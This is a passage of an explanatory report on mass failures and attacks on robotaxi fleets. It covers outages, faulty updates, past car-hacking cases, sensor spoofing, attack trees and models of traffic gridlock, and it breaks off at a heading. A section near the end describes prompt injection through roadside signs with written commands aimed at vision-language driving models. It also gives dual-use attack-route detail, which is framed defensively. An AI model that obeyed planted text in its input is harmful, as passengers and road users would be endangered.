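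Any more specific explanation is conjecture by outsiders. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Jiemian News that a communication breakdown between the cars and the backend was more likely than a driving software failure. Analysts cited by TechNode suggested that either a cloud communication problem or an algorithm flaw had triggered a safe stop in each car. In July, 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) presented a lost cloud connection as established fact but gave no source.

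The passengers' accounts fit a fault in Baidu's servers, or in the cars' data connection to them, better than a general network failure. Passengers called the police and posted on social media from the stranded cars, so the public mobile network cannot have failed completely. Voice calls to Apollo Go still worked in at least one car. Lu's car later drove itself to the shoulder, which suggests that its sensors and driving computers were sound or had recovered. The accounts do not rule out a software error that wrongly classified it as unsafe for part of the fleet to continue.

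Whatever the cause, stopping may have been a reasonable response for one car but harmful when a hundred did it at once. A single car that loses contact and stops with its hazard lights on is a nuisance, but one tow truck can remove it. Zhu thought the cars should at least have pulled over instead of stopping in traffic lanes.

Apollo Go suspended its Wuhan service on April 1 and returned four months later in three districts, mostly on suburban roads. China also stopped issuing new licences for autonomous vehicles, according to a Bloomberg report that Reuters could not verify (The Standard, *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage, Bloomberg News reports*). Pony.ai and WeRide kept their existing services running but could not add cars to their fleets. San Vicente (2026) reported in late July that the authorities had lifted the freeze (*La Chine autorise de nouveau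 la circulation des robotaxis*).

### The Cruise server outages of 2022

The evidence about Cruise is better because employees leaked it. WIRED's *Cruise's Robot Car Outages Are Jamming Up San Francisco* (2022) describes internal messages showing that nearly 60 cars in San Francisco lost touch with a company server over 90 minutes on the night of June 28, 2022, and stopped. As many as 20 of them blocked part of the downtown area, some in crosswalks. Elsewhere, stationary Cruise cars boxed in a driver and a bus for disabled passengers, and the driver escaped over the median after several minutes. Cruise had to send employees to move cars by hand, according to *A Swarm of Self-Driving Cruise Taxis Blocked San Francisco Traffic for Hours* (Stumpf, 2022).

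An earlier outage, on May 18, was shorter but cut Cruise off from its entire fleet for 20 minutes. Its staff could not see where the cars were, talk to the passengers, or remotely steer stopped cars to the roadside. Cruise's remedy for stranded cars relied on the same connection as the cars. This is the loss of redundancy that Rausand and Lundteigen describe, and it means that a company cannot count remote help as a safeguard against a backend failure unless that help uses a separate connection.

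Cruise disputed part of this account. A spokeswoman said that the cars stuck on May 18 "were able to move over" with the help of fallback systems, but according to the internal documents they stood in the street. Both could be true if the cars moved over late, or if only some of them did. She did not answer questions about several other incidents. An anonymous employee had written to the state's Public Utilities Commission that Cruise lost contact with its cars "with regularity" and sometimes needed a tow truck to recover them. One unsigned letter is weak evidence of how often this happened, but two outages in six weeks are consistent with its claim. The outages are known to have caused inconvenience and blocked traffic, with no reported injuries.

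### A faulty update: the Jeep 4xe

The clearest recent example of a faulty update involved cars with human drivers. On Friday, October 10, 2025, Jeep sent an infotainment software update to its 4xe plug-in hybrids. Over the weekend, some Wrangler owners who had installed it lost power while driving, according to *Jeep Software Update Causes Major Powertrain Glitches in Wrangler 4xe SUVs*. Others could not start their cars and needed a tow.

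An infotainment update could cut drive power because the car's computers exchange data. According to FCA US's owner letter, *Important Safety Recall*, the new software could leave communication incomplete between the telematics module, which connects the car to the outside world, and the processor that controls the hybrid drive. This could make the processor reset, and if that happened on the road, the car would lose drive power without warning.

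The manufacturer opened an investigation on October 14 and reported the defect to NHTSA on October 17. The recall covered 24,238 vehicles, and The EV Report (2025) reported no recorded accidents or injuries. According to Dealership Guy (2025), a trade newsletter, the company estimated that all the recalled vehicles had the defect and changed a setting on its servers to prevent further power losses while engineers worked on a permanent repair.

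If a Wrangler loses power, its driver can still steer it to the side of the road while it coasts. An empty robotaxi would need its ADS to do that, or whatever backup still worked if the same update had also disabled the ADS. Private owners also install updates at different times, which spreads out the failures. A robotaxi company that updates its cars overnight in the depot could send out the whole fleet the next morning with the same fault.

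### An event outside the fleet

An outside event can stop a fleet even when nothing in it is broken. Many cars face the same problem at once, and because they run the same software, they all respond in the same way. When a blackout put out traffic lights in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars flooded its remote staff with requests for confirmation. One critic asked Fortune (2025) what would have happened in an earthquake, with thousands of robotaxis blocking the road.

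Bad weather can expose a weakness in the same way. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo disclosed that on faster roads its cars might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane they could not safely cross. In a storm, this defect could affect every car near deep water, when emergency services are already busy. A long record of safe driving in good weather would not rule out many cars failing together, because their failures in those conditions are largely independent.

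### Limiting a bad update

The usual precaution is a staged rollout, in which a company installs new software on a few cars and watches them before extending the update step by step. In the Jeep case, a first stage of 1% would have been about 240 vehicles. Owners ran into the fault within a weekend, so a pause of a few days after that stage would probably have spared most of the other vehicles.

A small first group can take months or years to find a rare fault. Suppose a robotaxi company has 4,000 cars, each on the road for 20 hours a day, and starts with 40 of them. Those 40 would encounter a fault that appears once in 1,000 hours of driving within a day or two. A fault that appears once in 100,000 hours would take them about four months on average, although the full fleet would encounter it almost every day. Cruise expected the flaw behind its 2023 collision to recur at most once in 10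 million miles. If each car drove 200 kilometres (about 125 miles) a day, 40 cars would need more than five years to find it.

Staging also delays an update, which matters when the update repairs something dangerous. According to AutoSpies, Waymo sent out its hand-signal repair from mid-September to early November. During those roughly seven weeks, cars still waiting for the repair kept a fault that had already caused a crash. The company must meanwhile support two versions of its software, and its remote staff have to know that identical-looking cars may behave differently.

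When an update goes wrong, the remedy is rollback, a return to the previous version. This worked for the Jeep, and The Drive noted that owners could go back safely because the update had not repaired anything critical. If an update did repair something critical, the company has to choose between the new fault and the old one, which may be a security hole that attackers now know about. Each car also has to keep a copy of the old software, and engineers have to test that it still works with the current maps and servers. If the update has cut the car's own connection, someone has to go to the car.

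Neither precaution helps much with a weakness that was there from the start. Waymo's recall of June 2026 covered driving systems built since March 2022, and reverting to the previous version would not have helped if the earlier software also misread cones. Waymo could still switch off part of its service, so it kept its cars off the freeways. It lost the faster routes but continued to provide more than half a million trips a week on ordinary streets.

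### Surviving the loss of the backend

A company can split its backend into separate regions so that one failure reaches only some of its cars. Suppose a single backend fails once in five years and stops 1,000 cars. Four equally reliable regional backends, each serving 250 cars, would produce an outage somewhere about every 15 months, but each outage would stop only 250 cars. The average number of cars stopped over five years is the same, but 1,000 at once could overwhelm the company's field staff, who could probably handle 250.

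To keep all the cars running, the surviving regions also need enough spare capacity to take over the failed one's work. The company must pay for twice the capacity it normally uses if it has two regions, since each must be large enough for the whole fleet, and one and a half times if it has three. The regions must also be independent, because they will fail together if a login service they share breaks down or an engineer sends the same faulty setting to all of them. Similarly, a car with contracts from two mobile operators is better protected against a fault at one of them, but not against a power cut that shuts down both networks.

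The remaining option is to make the car able to finish its trip, or at least reach a proper stopping place, while offline. A mandatory Chinese national standard, in its final draft since June 2026, would require an ADS to control the car sensibly with its onboard systems when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails, as 凤凰网科技 reported in July.

The benefit could be large even if some cars still got stuck. If a car needs remote help once every two hours of driving on average, and 100 cars lose contact with ten minutes left on their trips, about eight would meet a problem they could not resolve and have to wait for a field team. The other 92 would drop off their passengers as planned. Companies do not publish how often their cars need help, so the real number of stuck cars could be much higher or lower.

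Building this ability is expensive because the onboard software has to handle situations that it could otherwise refer to a person, and the company has to test it with the connection switched off. Passengers also need a way to call for help that does not depend on the failed servers. Running offline also creates a safety risk, because nobody can send the car news of a newly closed road or order it to stop. That risk is serious if the fault, or an attacker, has affected the driving itself.

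## How attackers get into vehicles, company servers and sensors

An attacker can interfere with a robotaxi through the car's internal network, through the company's servers, or by giving its sensors false input. These routes differ in how close the attacker has to be and how many cars he can affect at once. Most of the public evidence comes from connected cars with human drivers, which researchers can buy and take apart, so applying it to robotaxis requires some care.

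### The car's internal network

Dozens of small computers control a modern car's brakes, engine, locks and windows. Many of them exchange messages over a shared pair of wires called the controller area network (CAN) bus. Each message begins with a number that gives its subject and priority, but nothing in it proves which computer sent it. A brake controller therefore can't tell whether a command came from the proper computer or from a hijacked radio.

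This design was reasonable in the 1980s, when cars had no outside connection and anyone who could reach the wires could also have cut the brake lines. It became dangerous when carmakers connected some of the same computers to the mobile network.

An intruder on a vehicle's data bus can replay genuine messages recorded earlier, flood the bus with high-priority messages so that legitimate commands do not get through, or forge commands to the brakes, steering or engine (Mollah, Wang and Fang, 2025, *Evaluating Vulnerabilities of Connected Vehicles Under Cyber Attacks by Attack-Defense Tree*).

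Researchers had been injecting such messages since 2010, but critics objected that an attacker would need close physical access to the car. Other researchers weakened that objection in 2011 by reporting remote control of some physical functions. Valasek and Miller (2015) set out to refute it in *Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle*, and their demonstration was much harder to dismiss.

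In July 2015, two security researchers took over parts of a Jeep Cherokee while a WIRED reporter was driving it. According to PBS, they were in a basement miles away. They got in through UConnect, the car's infotainment system, which accepted connections from the Sprint mobile network. An attacker needed access to that network but did not have to be near the car.

CERT Coordination Center's *Fiat Chrysler Automobiles UConnect allows a vehicle to be remotely controlled* (2015), a notice from a clearing house for software flaws, summarises the effects of the attack. The researchers could disable the transmission until the driver stopped and restarted the car. At lower speeds they could also shut off the engine, brake abruptly or disable the brakes. They could turn the steering wheel only when the car was in reverse.

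Fiat Chrysler recalled about 1.4 million vehicles in the United States. Two days after the story appeared, it also had the attackers' route blocked inside the mobile network, which protected cars without their owners doing anything. The permanent fix was a software update that closed the open connections, and owners had to install it themselves or visit a dealer. Miller and Valasek had attacked one car at a time, but any car with the same flaw could have been attacked.

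Two defences deal directly with the trust built into the bus. A gateway is a computer between parts of the car's network that passes on only approved kinds of message, so that a hijacked radio can't send messages to the brakes. With message authentication, the sender uses a secret key to compute a short code from the message and a running counter. The receiver repeats the calculation and ignores the message if the codes differ. Because the counter changes with each message, the receiver also rejects recordings of old messages.

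Message authentication is awkward to add to an old design because a message on the original CAN bus holds only eight bytes of data, and the authentication code has to share that space. It also does not help if the attacker controls a computer that legitimately holds the key. This matters especially for a robotaxi because the gateway must let through the ADS's constant steering and braking commands, so it cannot block an intruder who sends such commands from the driving computer.

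### The company's servers

An attacker who controls the backend does not need to defeat the car's internal defences, because the car normally obeys commands from there.

In March 2017 Jason Hughes, who dealt in parts from salvaged Teslas, told Tesla that he had gained control of the server it uses to communicate with its customers' cars. Electrek's *The Big Tesla Hack* made the story public three years later. Hughes had combined several minor flaws to reach the server, where another flaw let him pose as any car in the fleet using only its identification number. The server also gave him access to all of those numbers.

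To demonstrate the flaws, Hughes asked Tesla's head of software security for the identification number of a nearby car. From his home in North Carolina, he then moved that car in California using Summon, a feature that drives an empty Tesla a few dozen feet forwards or backwards. Tesla fixed the main flaw within hours and the others within days.

The claim that he controlled the entire fleet rests largely on his own account, because he moved only one car. But he also located the Electrek writer's car from its number, and Tesla evidently took the claim seriously, since it paid him $50,000, several times its normal maximum reward. Summon limited the harm he could have done. Similar access to a driverless fleet could do much more harm, because a robotaxi accepts destinations from its backend.

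At a Senate hearing in 2026, the Tesla executive Lars Moravy denied that anyone had ever been able to take control of the company's vehicles. He said that the driving controls were in a central layer that nobody could access from outside. Electrek's *Tesla exec tells Congress ‘no one has ever’ taken control of its vehicles* cited as counterexamples Hughes and the Keen Security Lab researchers who operated a Model S's brakes from 12 miles away in 2016. Moravy may be right about the protected layer in current cars, but such a layer would not necessarily have stopped Hughes, who used a command that Tesla had designed the car to accept.

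Later cases involved websites for car owners, dealers or staff. In *Hacking Kia*, the security researcher Sam Curry describes how he and his colleagues found in June 2024 that they could take over a Kia's remote functions in about 30 seconds if they knew its licence plate. They could locate, unlock and start the car, and in some models use its cameras. They could also add themselves as a second user without the owner's knowledge.

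By mid-August, Kia had a fix in place for flaws that left millions of its cars open to remote hacking, according to SoS-VO's *Millions of Kia Cars Were Vulnerable to Remote Hacking*. Accounts differ on where the flaws were. SC Media's *Researchers hacked Kia cars armed with only license plate numbers* places them in the owners' website and app, while Paganini (2024), in *Hacking Kia cars made after 2013 using just their license plate*, places them in the dealers' portal.

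Newer Kias were more exposed because they had more remote functions. According to Curry's list, an attacker could locate, unlock and start every listed model from 2022 to 2024. For most listed 2018 models, the attacker could do no more than locate the car.

The Subaru case is the clearest example of how one account can give attackers access to many vehicles. In November 2024 Curry and Shubham Shah took over an employee's account on the administration site for Subaru's connected-car service. Curry reports in *Hacking Subaru* that the account gave them access to almost every connected Subaru in the United States, Canada and Japan. They could start, stop, lock or unlock a car, and retrieve a year of its location history. Subaru fixed the flaw in less than a day.

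With a friend's permission, they added themselves to her car's list of authorised users and unlocked the car. She received no message about either action. Curry thinks such systems are hard to secure because many employees need broad access for their ordinary work, so an unusual search raises no suspicion.

These weaknesses persisted after the publicity. In early 2026 Shah and Curry got into the servers of two more carmakers, which they did not name. They could unlock and start connected cars in several countries, according to Tom's Hardware's *All net-connected vehicles from two major automakers allowed hackers to remotely unlock doors*. One carmaker had left administrator passwords where outsiders could read them. Both carmakers have since fixed the flaws.

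| Case | What the attacker needed | Cars within reach | What he could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jeep, 2015 | Access to one mobile network | About 1.4 million recalled | Disable the transmission; at low speed, interfere with the engine and brakes |
| Tesla, 2017 | Several server flaws | The whole fleet, by Hughes's account | Locate cars and move them a short distance |
| Kia, 2024 | Website flaws and a licence plate | Millions | Locate, unlock and start cars |
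| Subaru, 2024 | One employee's account | Nearly all connected Subarus in three countries | Locate, unlock, start and stop cars |
| Two unnamed makers, 2026 | Server flaws and exposed passwords | Connected cars in several countries | Unlock and start cars |

The Jeep attack gave the researchers the most dangerous control over a moving car. The server attacks reached enormous numbers of cars but mostly allowed theft, stalking or inconvenience, because the companies' servers could not direct where an ordinary car drove. Robotaxi servers can send cars to a destination, so an intruder might combine the reach of the Subaru attack with some control over movement. Attackers might also get in through the channel that remote staff use to help the cars.

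### Disrupting the service without a break-in

Some attackers don't need a security flaw. In San Francisco, 50 people each ordered a Waymo to the same dead-end street at the same time, and the cars caused traffic to pile up. Hong (2026), in *A San Francisco ‘tech prankster’ got 50 Waymos ordered onto the same street*, calls this a prank by its organiser, Riley Walz, and also a denial-of-service attack, which overwhelms a service with requests.

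Gadget Review's *Hackers Block US Road With 50 Self-Driving Cars in Cyber Attack* dates the event to July 2025 and reports that Waymo disabled rides within two blocks for hours. Hong reports that the interruption lasted until the next morning. The word "hackers" in the headline is misleading because the participants used the app as customers do.

Passwords and encryption would not have prevented this, since every request was valid. The dispatch software could have capped the number of cars sent to each street at what the street could hold. This cap would also help when a concert creates the same demand from real customers, although some of them would have to wait.

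### Deceiving the sensors and the driving software

An attacker can give a car false information from outside without breaking into its systems. The attacker generally has to be nearby or leave something at the roadside, so this method reaches fewer cars than an attack through a company's servers.

Satellite positioning is vulnerable because the signals are very weak by the time they reach the ground, and the format of the ordinary civilian signals is public. A nearby transmitter can drown them out (jamming) or imitate them so that the receiver calculates the wrong position (spoofing). Either can affect every receiver in range. Spoofing might cause a car that relied on satellites alone to calculate that it was on a parallel road.

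A robotaxi can also track its position with wheel sensors and lidar. If the satellite receiver shows that the car has moved 10 metres sideways in a second, but the wheels have rolled straight ahead and the lidar still matches the same row of buildings, the software can reject the satellite reading. A false position that drifts slowly is harder to detect, because each small change may look like normal error.

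Lidar measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses. A pulse takes about 133 billionths of a second to reach an object 20 metres away and return. If an attacker fires his own laser pulse at the sensor at the right moment, the lidar may record an object that is not there. Other interference can hide a real object. This is more dangerous because the car might not brake for a hidden pedestrian, whereas a phantom object usually makes it brake. The attacker needs a clear line of sight and must keep his beam on a moving sensor, so he would probably affect only one car at a time. Makers can vary the timing of the pulses to make them harder to imitate.

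Altering signs requires less equipment. Researchers have shown that a few carefully designed stickers can make image-recognition software misread a stop sign. The stickers stay in place after the attacker leaves and can affect every passing car with the same software. However, a robotaxi with a detailed map may already have the stop sign marked on it, and other traffic provides further clues.

A sign attack with a high success rate on single images may still fail to make a car miss the sign. A car that approaches from 50 metres away at 50 km/h, with a camera taking 10 pictures a second, will take about 36 pictures before it reaches the sign. If stickers fool the software in 80% of them, and the car needs five correct readings to accept the sign, it will still recognise the sign about 87% of the time.

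That calculation assumes that whether the sticker works in one picture is independent of whether it works in the next. Successive pictures are very similar, so a sticker that works in one may work in nearly all of them, and the car could miss the sign much more often than 13% of the time. But rain, dirt or changing light could also make the attack fail. Only tests with a moving car and its complete software can show how often the attack would succeed.

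Newer driving software may give attackers another way in. Some developers are using vision-language models, which are AI models that take both images and text as input, to interpret unusual road scenes. These models can also read words in the scene, so a sign with a written command might influence the model's answer as if the command had come from the developer. Security researchers call this prompt injection. Anyone who can print a sign could attempt it, and it could affect every passing car that runs the model.

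A self-driving car can't ignore all writing, because it has to obey a handwritten "ROAD CLOSED" sign after a flood. Tandon and colleagues also want cars to follow instructions from police officers, but an impostor could pose as an officer. It is safer to treat written words as evidence about the road and to keep conventional checks between the model and the controls. If the car reads an instruction to proceed on a placard but its lidar detects a person in the way, it should stay where it is.

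Residents hostile to robotaxis sometimes exploit the same weakness in a crude way by trapping the cars with traffic cones, which the software treats as obstacles. Cuthbertson, in *Waymo hit with costly cleanups after driver traps 30 robotaxis in egg attack spree*, reports that a Denver man was accused of carrying out more than 30 such attacks and throwing eggs at the cars. Waymo put the cleaning at $800 to $2,000 per car. Prosecutors declined to bring criminal charges and treated the case as a civil matter.

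Adding sensors would not prevent this, because the cones are real and the cameras, radar and lidar can all detect them correctly. Software that drove over cones whenever it classified them as a prank would create a much worse danger for road workers, and Waymo's cars have already driven into construction zones.

### Demonstrations and real attacks

Researchers demonstrated and reported the Jeep, Tesla, Kia and Subaru hacks. Their work proves that the routes existed, but not that criminals or governments used them. In 2015, Fiat Chrysler knew of no unauthorised remote hack of its vehicles outside research. Kia found no malicious use of its flaws, and Curry reports the same for Subaru. Electrek found no evidence that anyone had maliciously taken remote control of a Tesla on the road.

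As of late 2026, there seems to have been no publicly confirmed hack of a robotaxi fleet by criminals or a state. The known hostile acts against these fleets, such as the San Francisco prank and the Denver cones, interfered with the service from outside the companies' systems.

That record is only mildly reassuring. Companies usually search their own logs and decide what to publish, and an intruder who only watched might leave little trace. The Subaru test shows that an owner may not notice an intrusion either. Outsiders cannot check the police explanation of the Wuhan stoppage, although no evidence points to an attack.

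VicOne's *Beyond the Vehicle* reports that members of underground forums are discussing robotaxi companies in increasing detail and trying to gain access to their platforms and suppliers. VicOne sells security products to the car industry, so it benefits from alarm. Its report gives companies a reason to examine their suppliers more closely, but attempted access is much weaker evidence than a confirmed intrusion.

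### AI and the cost of finding flaws

AI could speed up all of these searches. Louay Abdelkader, a product director at the vehicle-software company QNX, told Hong that attackers can use it to find flaws and write the code to exploit them far faster than before. He offered no measurements, and his company stands to profit from concern about car security. Still, the claim is plausible for company websites, which an attacker can examine from anywhere. Shah and Curry spent a couple of weeks working out how one carmaker used its login system in 2026, and software that shortened that work would let an attacker try more companies. Attackers might still need an actual car to test an attack on its internal network. Companies have the advantage of seeing all their own code and can search it with the same tools before release, but one serious flaw left unfixed may be enough for an attacker.

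### What the main defences do

The company protects software updates by signing them. It uses a secret key to compute a digital signature from the update file. The car holds a matching public key, which can check signatures but not create them, and rejects any file that has changed since signing. With secure boot, the car repeats the check whenever its computers start.

A signature proves where the software came from but doesn't guarantee its quality. A faulty update from the company will pass the check, and so will a malicious one if the attacker has stolen the signing key. An attacker may also try to install an old version with a known security hole, since its signature is still valid. Cars can refuse older versions, but that makes it harder for the company to return to one when an update goes wrong, because it may have to sign the old software again under a new version number.

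Network separation limits how far an intruder can go. In 2015, the CERT Coordination Center recommended that carmakers isolate safety-critical systems from entertainment and remote communication, or carefully limit the connection between them. Ten years later, a faulty Jeep infotainment update could still cause the hybrid drive's processor to reset. The incident shows how hard complete separation is when a car's systems have legitimate reasons to exchange data, although it was an accident and does not show that an attacker could have used the same path.

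Least privilege means giving each person and program only the access they need. A customer-service employee might be able to unlock a car only while its owner has an open request, and a command to the whole fleet might need approval from two people. The backend can also limit how quickly each account can send commands. If one account can stop no more than 20 cars a minute, an intruder using that account would need 200 minutes to stop a fleet of 4,000, which gives the company time to notice.

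The same limit would hinder the company if it discovered a dangerous fault and had to stop every car at once. The company therefore needs an emergency command without the limit, which becomes the most valuable command for an attacker to steal. Requiring a second person's approval is probably worth the delay of perhaps a minute, as long as the two people do not log in through the same vulnerable system.

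Intrusion detection looks for signs that an attacker has got past the other defences. Rule-based detection recognises known patterns, such as messages that arrive too often. Anomaly detection learns what normal traffic looks like and flags departures from it, so it can catch new attacks but also raises more false alarms. If 4,000 cars each ran one check a minute for 20 hours a day, a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000 would still produce 48 false alarms a day from 4.8 million checks.

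The company also has to decide what a car should do after an alarm. If every alarm stops the car, an attacker who cannot control it can still halt it by triggering one. A car that only notifies staff may continue under an intruder's control until someone reads the message. A sensible compromise is to stop the car automatically only when there is strong evidence of an attack, such as forged braking commands, and to alert staff when the evidence is weaker.

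Checking sensors against each other is the main protection against false signals. These checks work best when an attack affects only one kind of sensor, as with a laser aimed at the lidar, but they offer little protection against a real object placed in the road to deceive the car.

### Ranking the defences with a tree

An attack-defence tree helps a company decide which of these measures to pay for first. The attacker's goal is at the top, and the branches below it are ways to achieve it. The tree joins steps with "and" if all of them are necessary, and with "or" if any one is enough. The designer then attaches a defence to each step.

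Here is a small attack tree for someone who wants to stop or redirect a robotaxi fleet. The percentages are invented for illustration and show the attacker's chance of completing each step within a year.

- Send false commands from the backend, or
  - take over a staff account (20%), and
  - find that it can command many cars (90%; defence: least privilege)
- install a malicious update, or
  - get into the update server (10%), and
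  - get past the signature check (5%; defence: better protection of the signing key)
- enter the cars through the mobile network
  - find an open connection (10%), and
  - cross into the driving controls (10%; defence: a stricter gateway)

If the steps are independent, the chance of completing a branch is the product of the chances of its steps. This is 0.2 × 0.9 = 18% for the backend branch, 0.5% for the update branch and 1% for the mobile branch. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (0.82 × 0.995 × 0.99), or about 19.2%. The table shows what happens when the company improves one defence at a time.

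| Improvement | Chance that any branch succeeds |
|---|---|
| None | 19.2% |
| Least privilege cuts the 90% step to 10% | 3.5% |
| A better-protected signing key cuts the 5% step to 1% | 18.9% |
| A stricter gateway cuts the 10% crossing to 2% | 18.6% |

In this example, least privilege helps by far the most because it closes the most likely route. The signing key and the gateway still matter because they keep the probability of the other two routes low. Different percentages would change the ranking. The steps are also not really independent, since someone who takes over an engineer's account may be able to use it to get into the update server.

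Mollah and colleagues avoid estimating probabilities. They give each of eight attacks a vulnerability score v from 0 (most secure) to 1 (most vulnerable), based on the defences against it:

- v = max{α(1 − n/5), αβ} when α is greater than 0
- v = max{1 − n/5, β} / 3 when α = 0

Here n is the number of defences, up to five. The weight α is 1 with no defence and 0.5 with one or two; the formula implies that it falls to 0 with three or more. The weight β is 1 with no intrusion detection, 0.67 with a basic system, 0.33 with one that combines rules with anomaly detection, and 0 with one that also learns to recognise new attacks.

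Against false commands to the brakes or steering, for example, the starting design authenticates commands but has no intrusion detection, so n = 1, α = 0.5 and β = 1. The score is the larger of 0.4 and 0.5, which is 0.5. The proposed improvement adds a plausibility check on each command and basic rule-based detection. If the detector counts as a third defence, the score falls to 0.67/3, or about 0.22. If it does not, n is only 2 and the score is about 0.34.

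This ambiguity is one reason not to read much into small differences between scores. Another is that the researchers chose the weights themselves rather than deriving them from measurements of how often attacks succeed. The formula also counts defences without accounting for their quality, so three weak ones can earn a better score than one strong one. Outsiders cannot easily compare the method with what companies do, because organisations rarely share their threat models. Czekster (2025) notes in *Showcasing standards and approaches for cybersecurity, safety, and privacy issues in connected and autonomous vehicles* that this is mainly because the models could expose weaknesses to attackers or competitors.

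For a robotaxi fleet, the most serious omission from the scores is the number of vehicles an attack can reach. In the starting design, false commands inside one car and credential theft both score 0.5, even if the stolen credentials would work on thousands of cars. A company could correct for this by multiplying each score by the number of cars the attacker could reach, which would move staff accounts and signing keys close to the top of its list.

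## How much harm a mass stoppage or attack could do

A fleet-wide failure can stop the cars or make them drive dangerously. Dangerous driving could kill far more people, but it is much harder to cause.

A mass stoppage is easy to cause because engineers design every robotaxi to stop when something is wrong. An accidental fault can stop the cars just by cutting them off from the backend or setting off their alarms. An attacker can do the same, or send a stop command that the cars accept as genuine, without having to defeat the safety systems.

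To make the cars crash, an attacker has to keep them moving and disable the checks that would halt them. He would have to alter the driving software or gain direct control of the steering and brakes in many cars before the company noticed. Control of dispatch is not enough, because a car sent to a false destination still brakes for pedestrians.

Only an attacker has a reason to make every car fail in the same minute. An accidental fault can also make a whole fleet drive badly, as Waymo's cars did at freeway construction zones. But the errors rarely happen all at once, so the company can withdraw the fleet after the first few.

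### How stopped cars block a city

*Cyber-physical risks of hacked Internet-connected vehicles* (Vivek, Yanni and colleagues, 2019) estimates how many stopped cars it would take to paralyse Manhattan. The paper is about hacked cars, but an accidental stoppage would block the streets in the same way.

They first simulated stopping randomly chosen cars on a three-lane road. Traffic came to a complete halt in about 85% of the runs and crept past the stopped cars in the rest. Those percentages mean little by themselves, because some runs stopped every car on the road. The more useful finding is that the outcome depended on the number of stopped cars per kilometre and hardly at all on the number of other cars.

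Two stopped cars in neighbouring lanes block both lanes if their centres are less than 14 metres apart, because other drivers can't weave between them. That distance is twice the space a car takes up in dense traffic. To block a wider road, a chain of such pairs has to reach from one side to the other, which physicists call percolation.

For a road of length L with ℓ lanes and n stopped cars in each lane, the chance P of a complete blockage is:

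- q = (s/L)(2 − s/L), the chance that two stopped cars in neighbouring lanes are less than s = 14 metres apart
- P = 1 − (1 − q^(ℓ−1))^(n^ℓ)

The exponent n^ℓ is the number of ways to pick one stopped car from each lane. On one kilometre of two-lane road with six stopped cars in each lane, q is about 0.028 and there are 36 pairs, so P is about 64%. Adding a third lane with six more stopped cars lowers P to about 15%. The formula closely matched the simulations, and it also matched recorded positions of real cars when the researchers marked some of them as stopped.

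They then took a map of Manhattan, closed each street at random with the probability from the formula, and checked which junctions were still connected. With fewer than about 10 stopped cars per kilometre of lane, only small parts of the network were cut off, and people almost anywhere could still reach a hospital or fire station. At about 13, the network split into pieces of similar size, and access to those services fell sharply. Above 20, nearly every street was blocked.

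Thirteen cars per kilometre of lane is about 10% of what Manhattan's streets can hold, or about 30% of the cars on them in moderate traffic. The share is smaller at rush hour, 20% according to *Hackers Could Use Connected Cars to Gridlock Whole Cities*, a press release from Georgia Tech, the university of most of the researchers. If 10% of cars stopped at rush hour, traffic would still inch along, but emergency vehicles could not get through quickly.

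Nobody has been able to test this prediction on a real city. New York's accident records show at most about 30 accidents at once, far too few to split the network.

### A real fleet against the threshold

Waymo's San Francisco Bay Area fleet, which Herger puts at more than 1,200 cars, is far below that threshold. It serves 350 square miles (about 900 square kilometres), from San Francisco to East San Jose, according to KALW's *Waymo expands service in South Bay* (2026). In that area, 1,200 cars would make up 20% of rush-hour traffic only if there were 6,000 cars on the road in total, and the real number must be many times higher.

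Density leads to the same conclusion. At 13 cars per kilometre of lane, 1,200 cars would fill 92 kilometres of lane, or about 100 metres for each square kilometre of the service area. A built-up area has many kilometres of lane per square kilometre, so the cars would fill only a small fraction of its lanes.

Manhattan's threshold may be too high for a city with narrower streets, where one stopped car can block the only lane in its direction. A much harsher assumption is that each stopped car completely closes the stretch of street between two junctions. If all 1,200 cars stopped inside San Francisco itself, which covers about 120 square kilometres, there would be about 10 in each square kilometre. On a grid with a street every 200 metres, they would close about 10 of the 50 stretches in each square kilometre. In theory, a large square grid stays largely connected until random closures remove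 about half of its links, so people could still cross the city, although often by a detour.

A robotaxi fleet of this size therefore could not stop traffic across a whole city by stopping at random. Hacking a maker of ordinary connected cars could come much closer. Honda, Toyota, Ford and General Motors each accounted for around 10% of the vehicles registered in New York State. Vivek and colleagues estimated that an attacker who disabled all the cars of any one of these makers at rush hour would have a more than 40% chance of causing city-wide disruption in Manhattan. Disabling the cars of two makers raised the chance above 95%.

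### Junctions, queues and elevated roads

A small fleet can still cause serious local disruption, especially if its cars stop close together. When 2,500 cars stopped in the simulation, more than 95% of Manhattan's streets typically stayed open, but in one run the cars happened to block over 70% of the roads in the neighbourhood just south of Central Park. Real robotaxis are more likely to bunch together than the simulated cars, because they gather where passengers are and stop where their software has a problem.

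Vivek and colleagues ignored junctions because they calculated that this would miss only about one blockage in the whole city. Their calculation treats a junction as an extra 20 metres of road, but a car that stops there can obstruct both streets. Junctions are also where self-driving cars get stuck when a power cut puts out the traffic lights.

The model also leaves out queues, which *Quantifying Urban Road Network Vulnerability and Resilience to Attacks* (Vivek, 2020) added. On a small test grid of 80 streets, where an average trip used five, one blocked street cut about 6% of routes. Every 25 cars that joined the queue filled one more street. After 500 cars, 21 streets would be blocked, including the first, which would cut 1 − (1 − 5/80)²¹, or about 74%, of routes.

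Vivek then used mobile-phone records to reconstruct rush-hour trips in Boston. About 10% of the quickest routes passed through a single junction, and almost 80% passed through the most important 5% of junctions, which were mostly near highways and central streets. When those junctions closed, stationary traffic filled half the city in two to four hours. Boeing and Ha (2024), in *Resilient by Design*, simulated trips in more than 8,000 urban areas and also found that losing the most central junctions did severe damage.

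The Boston result is close to a worst case because drivers in the model do not turn back or find another way, and nobody tows the stopped cars. In real cities, crashes block busy junctions fairly often without traffic filling half the streets. Still, the result shows why a company should clear the most central junctions first, and why the first hour matters.

Elevated roads are vulnerable because drivers behind a blockage may have no exit. The percolation formula gives 50 stopped cars scattered over 10 kilometres of a two-lane elevated carriageway about an 83% chance of blocking it somewhere, compared with about 4% on three lanes. Fifty cars are a small part of Waymo's Bay Area fleet, and about 100 self-driving cars stopped in Wuhan, some of them on elevated highways. If the cars can all reach the outside lane before they stop, the other lanes stay open.

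A blockage on a fast road can cause rear-end collisions. Otherwise, the main danger to life is probably the delay to ambulances and fire engines. San Francisco's emergency crews have already experienced such delays on a smaller scale.

### The estimate of 3,000 deaths

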